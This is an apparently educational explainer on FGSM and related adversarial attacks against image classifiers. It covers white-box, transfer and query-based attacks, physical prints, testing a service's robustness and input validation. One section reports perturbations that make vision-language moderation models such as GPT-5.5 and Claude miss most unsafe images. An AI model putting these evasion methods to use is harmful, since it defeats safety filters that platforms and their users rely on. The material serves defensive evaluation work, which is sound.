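FGSM is easiest with a copy of the network, but outsiders may still be able to use it when the operator keeps the weights on a private server. They may obtain the weights anyway, use the gradient of a similar model, or estimate the gradient from the classifier's outputs.

### Getting hold of the weights

The easiest target is a service that runs a published model unchanged, because the attacker can compute the exact gradient. Success then depends on the attack and the budget. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used ResNet-50's own gradients to alter 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16/255. FGSM made the network mislabel 49.2% of them, and an iterative version with ten smaller steps made it mislabel 99.6%.

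A model inside a phone app is only slightly better hidden, because it runs on hardware that the attacker owns. *A Review on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Image Classification Models* (Naik, Savant and Maas, 2025) points out that attackers may reverse-engineer the parameters of face-authentication apps and camera filters, which would make white-box attacks practical. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study of mobile apps in which 41% of those using machine learning did not protect their models at all. Encryption helps, but the weights usually have to be in memory in usable form while the app runs.

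Private servers leak too. Anyone could obtain the training data and code of one facial recognition service because its operator had misconfigured a web server. Raff, Benaroch and Farris recount this case in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* but still rate white-box attacks as impractical against most companies. They make exceptions for companies that have already suffered a data theft and for models shipped to users. Their rating assumes that the weights start out secret, which is not true of a company serving a public model.

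### Fine-tuned public models

Many operators fine-tune a network that someone else trained on public pictures, replacing its last layer with one for their own categories and continuing to train it on their own data. The resulting private model shares its structure, and often many of its weights, with a file anyone can download. Raff and colleagues point out that networks pretrained on ImageNet are such common starting points that an attacker can easily guess some of the details. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Safety in Embodied AI* that systems built on newer image encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP inherit the encoders' weaknesses.

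The attacker doesn't have the operator's last layer and so cannot compute the operator's loss. A common substitute is the distance between an earlier layer's output for the altered picture and its output for the original. Backpropagation works on this distance just as it does on the loss, and a large enough change at that layer is likely to disrupt whatever the operator has built on top of it. At the original picture, the squared distance and its gradient are both zero, so an FGSM step from there would change nothing. The attacker therefore has to add a little random noise to the picture before taking the step.

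If the operator froze the early layers and trained only the last one, the attacker's copy of the early layers is exact. The more the operator retrained, the less reliable the gradient computed from the copy becomes. Raff and colleagues cite a 2021 evaluation in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. These figures are a rough guide at best, since they cover partial knowledge in general rather than fine-tuned image classifiers.

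### Substitute models and transfer

An attacker who knows nothing about the target's origins can still try a transfer attack, which uses adversarial examples made on another model for the same task. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* included an early test with two maxout networks for handwritten digits, one trained normally and the other trained partly on FGSM examples. Examples made on the normally trained network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, while examples made on the adversarially trained network caused a 40.9% error rate on the normally trained one.

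White-box FGSM, which uses the target network's own gradient, caused error rates of 89.4% on the ordinary network and 17.9% on the adversarially trained one. Compared with these white-box examples, examples made on a substitute network were less than half as effective against the ordinary network but slightly more effective against the adversarially trained one. A white-box FGSM score is therefore not an upper limit on what an outsider can achieve.

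In newer tests, the percentage of pictures mislabelled depended heavily on the target's design and on the attack. The table gives the results from Wang, Ge and colleagues, who made all the examples on ResNet-50 with the same budget of 16/255. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, like ResNet-50. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another.

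| Attack | ResNet-50 (white-box) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

The plain iterative attack succeeds almost every time on ResNet-50 but less often than FGSM on every other network, because its extra steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of ResNet-50. Momentum reduces this overfitting by carrying part of each step's direction over to the next. OPS combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image and keeps only the directions that work across all of them. Nearly all OPS examples may fool a classifier that withstands nearly all transferred FGSM examples.

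These rates include mistakes that a network would make on unaltered pictures. An adversarially trained network in the same study mislabelled about 40% of pictures under each of the first three attacks, which suggests that most of those were ordinary mistakes. Some of FGSM's 11.9% against ViT probably consists of ordinary mistakes too. Success rates also depend on the direction of transfer. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that examples made on Inception-v3 fooled a ViT much less often than examples made on the ViT fooled Inception-v3.

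A budget of 16/255 is generous to the attacker. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine transfer attacks on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Against 68 ordinary networks, examples made on other ordinary networks raised the average error rate from 24.2% to 57.4%. The strongest attack raised it to 71.1%, while the weakest hardly changed it. Against 17 defended networks from a public robustness benchmark, examples made on ordinary networks raised the average only from 28.3% to 30.0%, and examples made on other defended networks raised it to between 31.8% and 32.7%.

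Hiding whether the model is defended helps an operator only slightly, even though attackers do better when their substitute matches the target in this way. Fenaux and colleagues calculated that disclosure lowered the defender's accuracy on ImageNet by at most 0.64 percentage points.

In both of these 2026 studies, the substitute and the target were trained on the same 1,000 categories, usually with the same public images. An attacker has less to imitate when an operator's categories and training data are private, so attacks on such a service would probably transfer less often than the rates above.

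### Estimating a gradient from answers

If a service returns probabilities, an attacker can use queries to measure the gradient of the loss. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly, sends the picture, and checks whether the loss goes up or down. FGSM needs only the sign of each change, so one query for each pixel value and one for the original picture are enough in principle. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, a single gradient takes 150,529 queries.

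Testing one pixel at a time would also fail on many services. With weights of about 0.001, as in the earlier linear example, raising one pixel by one grey level moves the score by about 0.000004, which is lost if the service rounds its probabilities to four decimal places. Practical methods therefore change many pixels at once and use the combined effects to find a useful direction. Of the methods that Naik and colleagues compare, Zeroth Order Optimization estimates gradients and needs many queries, while Square Attack and HopSkipJump need far fewer. The boundary attack needs only labels. It starts from a picture the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original, keeping only the moves that leave the answer wrong.

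Recent methods need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST, so this attack takes little effort against a service that allows unlimited uploads. However, the attacker has to send all those images to the victim, who can limit and monitor repeated queries. A transfer attack may need only one upload, which is why Fenaux and colleagues consider it the most realistic threat of the three.

### Saving, resizing and compressing

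Very small changes may be lost when the attacker saves the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file. If the attack raises a pixel's value from 120 to 120.4, saving the file rounds it back to 120. If the attack raises it to 121, a lossless format such as PNG preserves that value exactly.

On the 0-to-1 scale, rounding removes any change smaller than half of 1/255, or about 0.002. An FGSM perturbation with a budget of 0.001 therefore vanishes. With a budget of 0.003, rounding enlarges each change to a full level, or 0.0039, so the saved image exceeds the budget. Software that truncates instead of rounding drops an increase of 0.4 of a level but turns a decrease of the same size into a full level. An attack that works on unsaved values may therefore behave differently in the file that a service receives.

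When a service halves a picture's width and height by simple averaging, each new pixel is the mean of four old ones. If the attack changes each of those four by ε with random signs, the changes partly cancel and leave a typical change of half of ε, whereas changes of the same sign leave the full ε. An attacker who includes the resizing step in the backpropagation automatically gets changes of the same sign, because all four pixels affect the network through the same average and so have gradients of the same sign.

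A crop in an unexpected place shifts the perturbation relative to the network's input grid. Attackers who don't know the exact preparation steps can compute gradients on randomly resized and padded copies of the image. This technique also improves transfer to other models. In tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues, it raised the momentum attack's success rate against Inception-v3 from 37.4% to 57.1%.

JPEG compression does more damage to an FGSM perturbation. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of smooth and rapidly varying patterns, and stores the rapidly varying ones less precisely. The perturbation often changes sign from one pixel to the next, so much of it is in the patterns that JPEG stores less precisely. Some operators deliberately compress uploads to weaken such perturbations.

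In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how often altering successful adversarial images restored the correct label, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and perturbations of up to 16/255 per pixel. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM examples. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80% or 90% for iterative attacks, but none undid every example. FGSM examples were the least affected overall.

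### Photographs of prints

A camera adds its own distortions, and an attacker who can only place an object in front of it cannot control individual pixels. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether small perturbations still work under these conditions. They printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a hand-held phone, cropped the pictures out and gave them to Inception-v3, the network they had used to compute the attacks. Each row of the table comes from its own random sample of about 100 pictures, so comparisons within a row are the most reliable. The least-likely-class attack is iterative and aims for the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

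| Attack | ε (grey levels) | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of clean prints | Successful examples undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | 8 | 30.4% | 49.0% | 70.6% | 33.3% |
| FGSM | 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% | 46.7% |
| FGSM | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
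| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

FGSM was about as effective in print as in the digital file at 16 levels, but it lost most of its effect at two. The least-likely-class attack was the strongest digitally and the weakest in print, probably because it depends on exact pixel values, which is also why plain iterative attacks transfer badly. Kurakin and colleagues also fooled a phone app that ran a different model, but they demonstrated this on only a few prints and did not measure a success rate.

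None of these attacks accounted for the printer or camera. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and accounted for both. They printed the picture, photographed it, computed the gradient on the photograph, and applied its signs to the digital original. This works because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens the matching spot in the photograph, so the gradient has the same sign for both even when its size differs.

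A plain 12-step attack with a budget of 4/255 fooled the network on all six test pictures in digital form, but the network labelled three of them correctly once they were printed. When the attack's calculation included the photographs, the same budget left none correct. FGSM also left none correct, but needed a budget of 16/255. Six pictures are too few to give a reliable success rate. The attacker also needs the model's weights and, for an iterative attack, a new print and photograph at every step. Still, the result shows that ordinary printing and photography do not reliably prevent the attack.

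Whole products are harder to fool than single networks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four commercial car models. They used substitute models to compute conspicuous printed patterns meant to hide a stop or speed-limit sign. In 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute and car, the attack had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

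Part of the reason may be that the cars' systems store a detected sign until the car has passed it. An attack meant to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. If the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each of 20 such moments, the sign stays hidden on only 12% of approaches. The same design helps an attacker who wants the car to register a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. With only a 10% chance at each of the 20 moments, that attack would succeed on 88% of approaches.

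### Whether real attackers use gradients

There is little sign that anyone outside research has used these methods. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In slides about the work, Apruzzese (2023) says the team found no evidence of a real incident resulting from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

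The researchers also examined a commercial phishing detector that applies image classifiers to screenshots of web pages. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. They went through 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples, then studied how each one worked. The methods were simple, and none required a gradient. Attackers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades.

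This is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are absent, because the sample contained only pages on which the detector was unsure. FGSM can make a classifier give wrong answers with very high confidence, as it did with the maxout networks, and the sample would have excluded any page that the detector confidently passed as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can prove from a picture alone how it was made.

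Cost may be one reason attackers prefer simpler methods. The head of AI at the security company Sophos, quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, argued that the expense lies in building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than in computing an adversarial example. A real service may also have several other defences. At Facebook, the content classifier is the last of four layers, after checks for automation, illegitimate access and suspicious activity, and blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them.

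Raff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after reviewing eight supposedly real-world cases, most from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Many turned out to be demonstrations by researchers with no malicious intent. In one of the more serious cases, someone reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance, found text that it associated with safe programs, and added that text to malicious files. This was easier than using gradients, even with access to the product. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also reports no concrete evidence of gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search.

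An operator will therefore probably see blurred logos long before any FGSM attacks. But blurring and cropping are visible, so they are of little use when the picture also has to look normal to a human reviewer or other users. Gradient methods are most useful in that situation.

### Vision-language models as classifiers

Some services now classify images with a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and answers in words. A moderation service, for instance, can ask whether an image is unsafe. Small perturbations can fool these models too, including perturbations computed on other models. The evidence comes from attacks designed to transfer between models, so it doesn't establish how often a single FGSM step would work.

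In a moderation test in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), perturbations reduced the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. In a separate test of image descriptions, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high increased the attack's success rate from 64% to 70%. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 all described the same altered picture of a panda as a dog.

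People can sometimes see these perturbations. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), with a budget of 16 grey levels, people judged about 32% of the altered pictures to be perturbed. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes zoomed in on the affected area, and in one case its output described the picture as "glitchy", but its final answer was still close to what the attacker wanted.

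Vulnerability varies widely between models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports success rates above 45% for targeted attacks on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at larger budgets, but only about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget tested. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested attacks that altered both pictures and their captions. One of them succeeded about 69% of the time against two small GPT-4.1 models, and 33% and 47% of the time against two small GPT-5 models.

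## Measuring how exposed a classifier is

Published attack success rates were measured on other networks and images, with different perturbation limits, so they are only a rough guide to the risk for a particular service. The service's owner can measure that risk directly, because having the weights gives the owner the same access as a white-box attacker.

### The exposure test

A basic test has five steps:

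1. Fix the pixel scale and the budgets. On the 0-to-1 scale, ε values of 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 cover the budgets common in tests on photographs, and whole grey levels survive saving.
2. Select labelled test pictures that resemble what the service receives and that played no part in training.
3. Run FGSM at each ε, computing the gradient through the service's own resizing, cropping and normalisation. The gradient at the original picture does not depend on ε, so one backward pass per picture is enough for all the budgets.
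4. Save each altered picture in a lossless format such as PNG, reload it, and check that the largest pixel change equals ε.
5. Send the reloaded files through the whole service and count the correct answers.

The run at ε = 0 is a check on the code. If accuracy in that run is lower than the classifier's ordinary accuracy, the code is probably preparing the images incorrectly.

Suppose the classifier labels 920 of 1,000 pictures correctly before the attack and 300 after it. Robust accuracy is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. Attack success is the share of initially correct pictures that the classifier mislabels after the attack, which is 620 out of 920, or 67.4%. Pictures mislabelled before the attack still count as wrong after it, since an attacker can leave them unchanged. Inkawhich's code follows this rule by skipping those pictures but still dividing by the total number of test pictures.

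An owner needs both robust accuracy and attack success. A second classifier that gets 600 pictures right before the attack and 300 after it also has a robust accuracy of 30%, but attack success against it is only 50%. Attack success alone would make it look safer than the first, although it gets no more of the attacked pictures right and far fewer of the ordinary ones. Definitions of attack success also vary. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) counts every wrong answer and divides by the total number of pictures, which would give 70% for the first classifier.

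Robust accuracy can be measured more precisely with more test pictures. A measured robust accuracy of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 pictures and about 9 points with 100.

Some wrong answers also matter more than others. On ImageNet, an attack counts as successful if it makes the classifier label a German shepherd a Doberman, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that such an error may not be meaningful. The owner of a moderation filter could test only banned pictures and count only those the filter lets through.

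### Stronger attacks within the same budget

FGSM tries one perturbation per picture at each budget. A changed label proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that picture at that budget, but if the label stays the same, a different perturbation within the budget might still change it. The 30% in the example is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which may be much lower. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which Goodfellow co-wrote, advises against using FGSM as the only attack and says it was never meant to be a strong test of robustness.

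The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in small steps of size α, recomputing the gradient each time. After every step it pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) took 20 steps of one grey level each, with a limit of 16 levels on the total change to any pixel. If the gradient at a pixel changes sign along the way, later steps can reverse the earlier change, which is impossible in a single-step attack.

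Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts this process from a random point within the budget and often repeats it from several. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starts around the same picture and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used typical settings, with 20 steps of ε/4 and three random restarts, and kept the worst result for each picture.

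The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a penalty, and it searches for a good value of the constant. The penalty falls to zero once the wrong class has the highest logit. The attack produces a distance for each picture, so one run estimates robust accuracy at every budget. It has versions for L∞, L2 and L0, but only the L∞ version is directly comparable with FGSM.

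*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) presents AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings so that nobody has to tune them. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the classifier's scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail to make the classifier mislabel it.

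Counting a picture as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than using the strongest single attack. If one attack leaves 300 of 1,000 pictures correctly classified and another leaves 280, but only 210 are classified correctly under both, the bound is 21% rather than 28%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from papers about defences. For all but one, the attack gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. For one MNIST network, a mathematical proof guaranteed a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% on the test images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Most networks have no such proof, so the attack gives only an upper bound on their robust accuracy.

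### How much FGSM can miss

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compared these attacks on three undefended networks, using 100 correctly classified pictures for each. They rounded the altered pictures to 8 bits before scoring them, so the results apply to ordinary image files. The Carlini–Wagner rows are for the L∞ version, which had to produce a particular wrong label, a harder task than producing any wrong label.

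| Pictures and network | Attack | Success | L∞ change | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, seven-layer network | FGSM | 46% | 0.302 | 0.002 |
| | Basic iterative | 91% | 0.302 | 0.01 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.251 | 51 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | FGSM | 85% | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| | Basic iterative | 92% | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.012 | 225 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | FGSM | 99% | 0.008 | 0.02 |
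| | Basic iterative | 100% | 0.004 | 0.2 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 99% | 0.006 | 211 |

The MNIST network misclassified 91% of the digits under the iterative method but fewer than half under FGSM at the same perturbation budget. An owner who ran only FGSM would have concluded that most of the digits were safe. With a sample of 100, each rate has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the gap.

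The success rates look closer for the colour pictures, but the iterative method reached them with half the change. On ImageNet, it fooled the network on every picture while changing each pixel by no more than about one grey level.

These results suggest starting with FGSM, because it takes almost no compute and a high success rate, like the 99% on ImageNet, is enough to show that an undefended classifier is badly exposed. If the success rate is low, PGD is the next test, since a classifier that resists FGSM may still be vulnerable to it. AutoAttack is worth the extra compute when a substantial share of pictures survives PGD. A classifier with a defence also needs to be tested with attacks designed around that defence.

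### Faults that make a classifier look robust

An attack can fail because of a fault in the test, and the resulting robust accuracy looks the same as that of a robust classifier.

The simplest mistake is to apply ε after normalisation. Inkawhich's tutorial code divides the digit pictures by a standard deviation of 0.3081, so a change of 0.3 on the normalised scale is only 0.092 on the 0-to-1 scale. With a change that small, the tutorial's network still gets more than 90% of the digits right, compared with 16.5% at a true 0.3. The mistake is visible in the saved files, where the largest change is about 24 grey levels instead of about 76.

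A saturated softmax can stop the attack. If the correct logit leads all the others by 110, each of the other probabilities is about 10⁻⁴⁸ or less, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The correct class then has a probability of exactly 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to every logit is zero, and FGSM returns the image unchanged. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any labels, so the classifier is no harder to fool.

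Croce and Hein tested a published defence, a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, that kept 79.67% accuracy under their version of PGD with the usual loss but only 40.22% under the whole of AutoAttack. Its gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax was enough to give a much more accurate measure of its robustness. Another remedy is to use a loss based on differences between logits. An owner can detect the problem by counting zeros in the gradient or unchanged pictures among the saved files.

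A network trained on FGSM examples can classify attacked pictures more accurately than clean ones, an effect called label leaking. An Inception-v3 that Kurakin and colleagues trained this way correctly classified 76.6% of clean ImageNet pictures, but 88.7% of the same pictures after FGSM had altered them by 8 grey levels. FGSM had computed each perturbation from the true label, and the network had apparently learned to recognise the label from the perturbation.

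The obvious sign of label leaking is a robust accuracy above the clean accuracy. A test that counts initially misclassified pictures as wrong throughout cannot detect this, so an owner who suspects leaking should also run FGSM on those pictures and count how many become right. Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing the attack from the network's predicted label instead of the true one. This makes no difference for pictures the network already gets right, because the two labels are the same. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) casts further doubt on the remedy, reporting leaking even when the attack did not use true labels.

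Testing with iterative attacks is a better safeguard against overestimating a classifier's robustness, since their perturbations are less predictable. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step attacks aimed at the least likely label. When each pixel could change by up to 8 grey levels, the network was about 75% accurate against that attack and 3% accurate against the iterative version.

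Saturation is one cause of gradient masking, in which gradients become useless to an attacker although the model remains easy to fool. Athalye and colleagues describe other causes, including operations with no useful slope, random changes to the input, and very long chains of computation. Seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference relied on masked gradients. Attacks that worked around the masking broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

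Masking can also arise in a service with no deliberate defence. If the preparation code rounds pixels to whole grey levels, the slope of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation through it gives no useful gradient. The tester can pass the gradient through the rounding step unchanged, while still rounding the altered pictures when scoring them.

### Checks on the result

Three comparisons expose many of these faults.

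- **Success should rise with ε.** At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so accuracy above random guessing at that budget means the attack is not working properly. The check is less reliable for one-step attacks, which can overshoot. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, an ordinary Inception-v3 had an accuracy of 27.2% under a one-step attack of 8 grey levels and 29.5% at 16. Under the iterative version, accuracy fell from 1.8% to 0.7%.
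- **Many steps should do at least as well as one.** If they do worse, the iterative attack may have the wrong step size or be stuck. Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps. If success rises noticeably, the attack had not finished.
- **White-box attacks should do at least as well as transfer and query attacks.** The adversarially trained maxout network of 2014, which transferred examples fooled slightly more often than white-box ones, narrowly fails this check. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests fails it clearly. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 20.4% of pictures correct, while the three gradient attacks left between 32.3% and 79.3%.

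The last comparison is most informative when made picture by picture, because the two attacks may have similar average success rates even though the query attack succeeds on many pictures where the gradient attack fails. Those pictures are the ones to investigate. Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence can still pass every check on their list, so passing them all makes the measured robust accuracy more credible but does not prove it.

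Durgule recorded how the loss and gradient changed at each PGD step on networks trained to recognise pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and gradient patterns, so smooth changes in loss and gradient during an attack are not evidence of robustness. The number of steps before the label changed distinguished the networks better.

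### Tools and practice in 2026

FGSM remains in use as a first test. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses it as the main gradient-based test of robustness, though it notes that PGD is substantially stronger. The known mistakes in testing robustness have not changed much, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still lists gradient masking, poorly chosen attack settings and too narrow a range of attacks.

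RobustBench is a public leaderboard that compares defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It covered more than 120 models when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) was published. Because a later attack may lower a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard also lists the lowest robust accuracy known for each model.

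Free libraries such as CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) provide ready-made attacks, but two libraries' versions of the same attack can perform very differently. Cinà and colleagues used their benchmark, AttackBench, to compare 102 attacks on nine networks. They scored each attack by how close it came, across all budgets, to the best result any of the attacks achieved. On CIFAR-10, the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Some library attacks also crashed or mishandled label numbers.

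In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) mistakenly omit the sign function from the FGSM formula, so anyone who coded the attack from that formula would be testing a different attack. They advise reporting the library's version number, the attacks and all their settings, because a bug fix can change a score. An exposure report should also give the pixel scale, the preparation steps and the file format.

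Before testing their own classifier, owners can try the chosen tool on a public network whose AutoAttack score they can look up. If the network classifies far more pictures correctly under the tool's attack than under AutoAttack at the same budget, the tool's attack is too weak or the test code is faulty.

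## Validating and cleaning images before classification

Input validation rejects files that are malformed or outside permitted limits, but it has no effect on a competently made FGSM image. Input transformation alters the pixels and sometimes restores the correct label. How often it succeeds depends heavily on the kind of image and the filter.

### What each check stops

The table lists the usual checks. Its last column gives each check's outcome for a 224 by 224 colour photograph that an attacker altered with FGSM (ε = 8/255) and saved as an ordinary 8-bit PNG.

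| Check | What it stops | The FGSM picture |
|---|---|---|
| File type, read from the first bytes | Scripts and documents with a picture's file name, and formats the service doesn't need | A genuine PNG |
| File size | Uploads that fill the disk or block the connection | Slightly larger than the original |
| Width and height, read before decoding | Small files that expand to gigabytes | Same dimensions as the original |
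| Channel count and bit depth | Transparency, 16-bit values | Three channels of 8 bits |
| Numeric range | Negative, oversized, infinite or undefined values | Every value from 0 to 1 |
| Decoding in an isolated process | Malformed files that crash or take over the decoder | Decodes without errors |
| Re-encoding | Hidden data and metadata | Same pixels, if the new format is lossless |

The file type check has to be based on the file's contents because anyone can rename a file. All PNG files share their first eight bytes, and all JPEG files share their first two.

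An image's dimensions are worth checking before decoding because a small compressed file can expand to take up a lot of memory. A plain white PNG of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels can be stored in about 3 MB but takes up 2.7 GB of memory once decoded. The dimensions are in the file's header, so software can reject the image without decoding the rest.

Channel checks matter because a classifier may otherwise receive a different picture from the one people see. A PNG can have a fourth channel for transparency. A browser blends transparent pixels with the page behind them, but if preparation code drops the fourth channel, the classifier receives colours that nobody saw. Blending every picture with a fixed background prevents this, as long as the classifier and any human reviewer both get the blended version. Phones accidentally cause a similar mismatch when they save a photograph sideways with a tag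 recording the rotation needed, because some software ignores the tag.

Bit depth has a small direct effect on FGSM attacks. A 16-bit PNG has 65,536 levels per channel, so it preserves changes that would be lost in an 8-bit file. Converting every upload to 8 bits removes these changes, but most attacks use larger ones.

Range checks are mainly for services that accept arrays of numbers instead of image files, since an 8-bit file cannot hold a value above 255. These checks can miss NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point code for an undefined result. Every less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that rejects values below 0 or above 1 lets it through, while a rule that accepts only values from 0 to 1 stops it.

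Decoding is the riskiest step for the server because a decoder is a complicated program that processes bytes chosen by a stranger. In 2023, attackers exploited a memory error in libwebp, a library that many programs use to read WebP images. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping the decoder up to date, running it in a separate process with limits on memory and time, and accepting few formats.

Re-encoding writes the decoded pixels to a new file and discards everything else, including location data and anything appended after the picture. Later stages then never have to open the original file. Re-encoding as JPEG also alters the pixels, so it counts as a transformation.

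### Pictures that change when resized

An image-scaling attack hides one picture inside another so that the hidden one appears when software shrinks the image. If a service reduces uploads from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224 using nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, it keeps only one pixel from each block of 100. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can write a second picture into them. A person viewing the upload sees the first picture with some speckling, but the classifier receives only the second.

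Bilinear scaling is not necessarily safer. OpenCV, a widely used image library, reads only four pixels for each new one by default, so when each new pixel replaces a block of 100, an attacker needs to control just 4% of the upload. If the software averages the whole block instead, turning one of its pixels from black to white changes the average by only 1% of the range, and an attacker can't change the small picture much without visibly changing the large one. Pillow, another common library, includes all the pixels in its bilinear method when it shrinks a picture.

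The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the final size but nothing about the classifier, which may correctly label the picture it receives. Limiting the dimensions of uploads makes the attack harder to hide. If the service only ever halves the width and height, the attacker has to overwrite at least a quarter of the pixels, which is much easier to see. Human reviewers should look at the resized picture, where a swap is obvious.

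Averaging pixels during resizing does not stop FGSM if the attacker computes the gradient through the resizing step, and an image uploaded at exactly 224 by 224 pixels may not need resizing.

### Why a clipped FGSM picture passes

With ε = 8/255, FGSM could raise a pixel at level 252 to 260, which clipping reduces to 255, the highest valid level. A pixel at level 100 becomes 92 or 108, both valid. After clipping, every pixel value in the altered image is one that an ordinary photograph could contain.

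For a picture of this size, the checks accept any combination of 150,528 whole numbers from 0 to 255, including both the original photograph and its FGSM version. Stricter limits would not separate the two, because the attacker starts from a picture that passes and FGSM doesn't change its format, dimensions or channels. The perturbation makes a PNG file larger, but a file-size limit that allows for grainy photographs will allow for that too.

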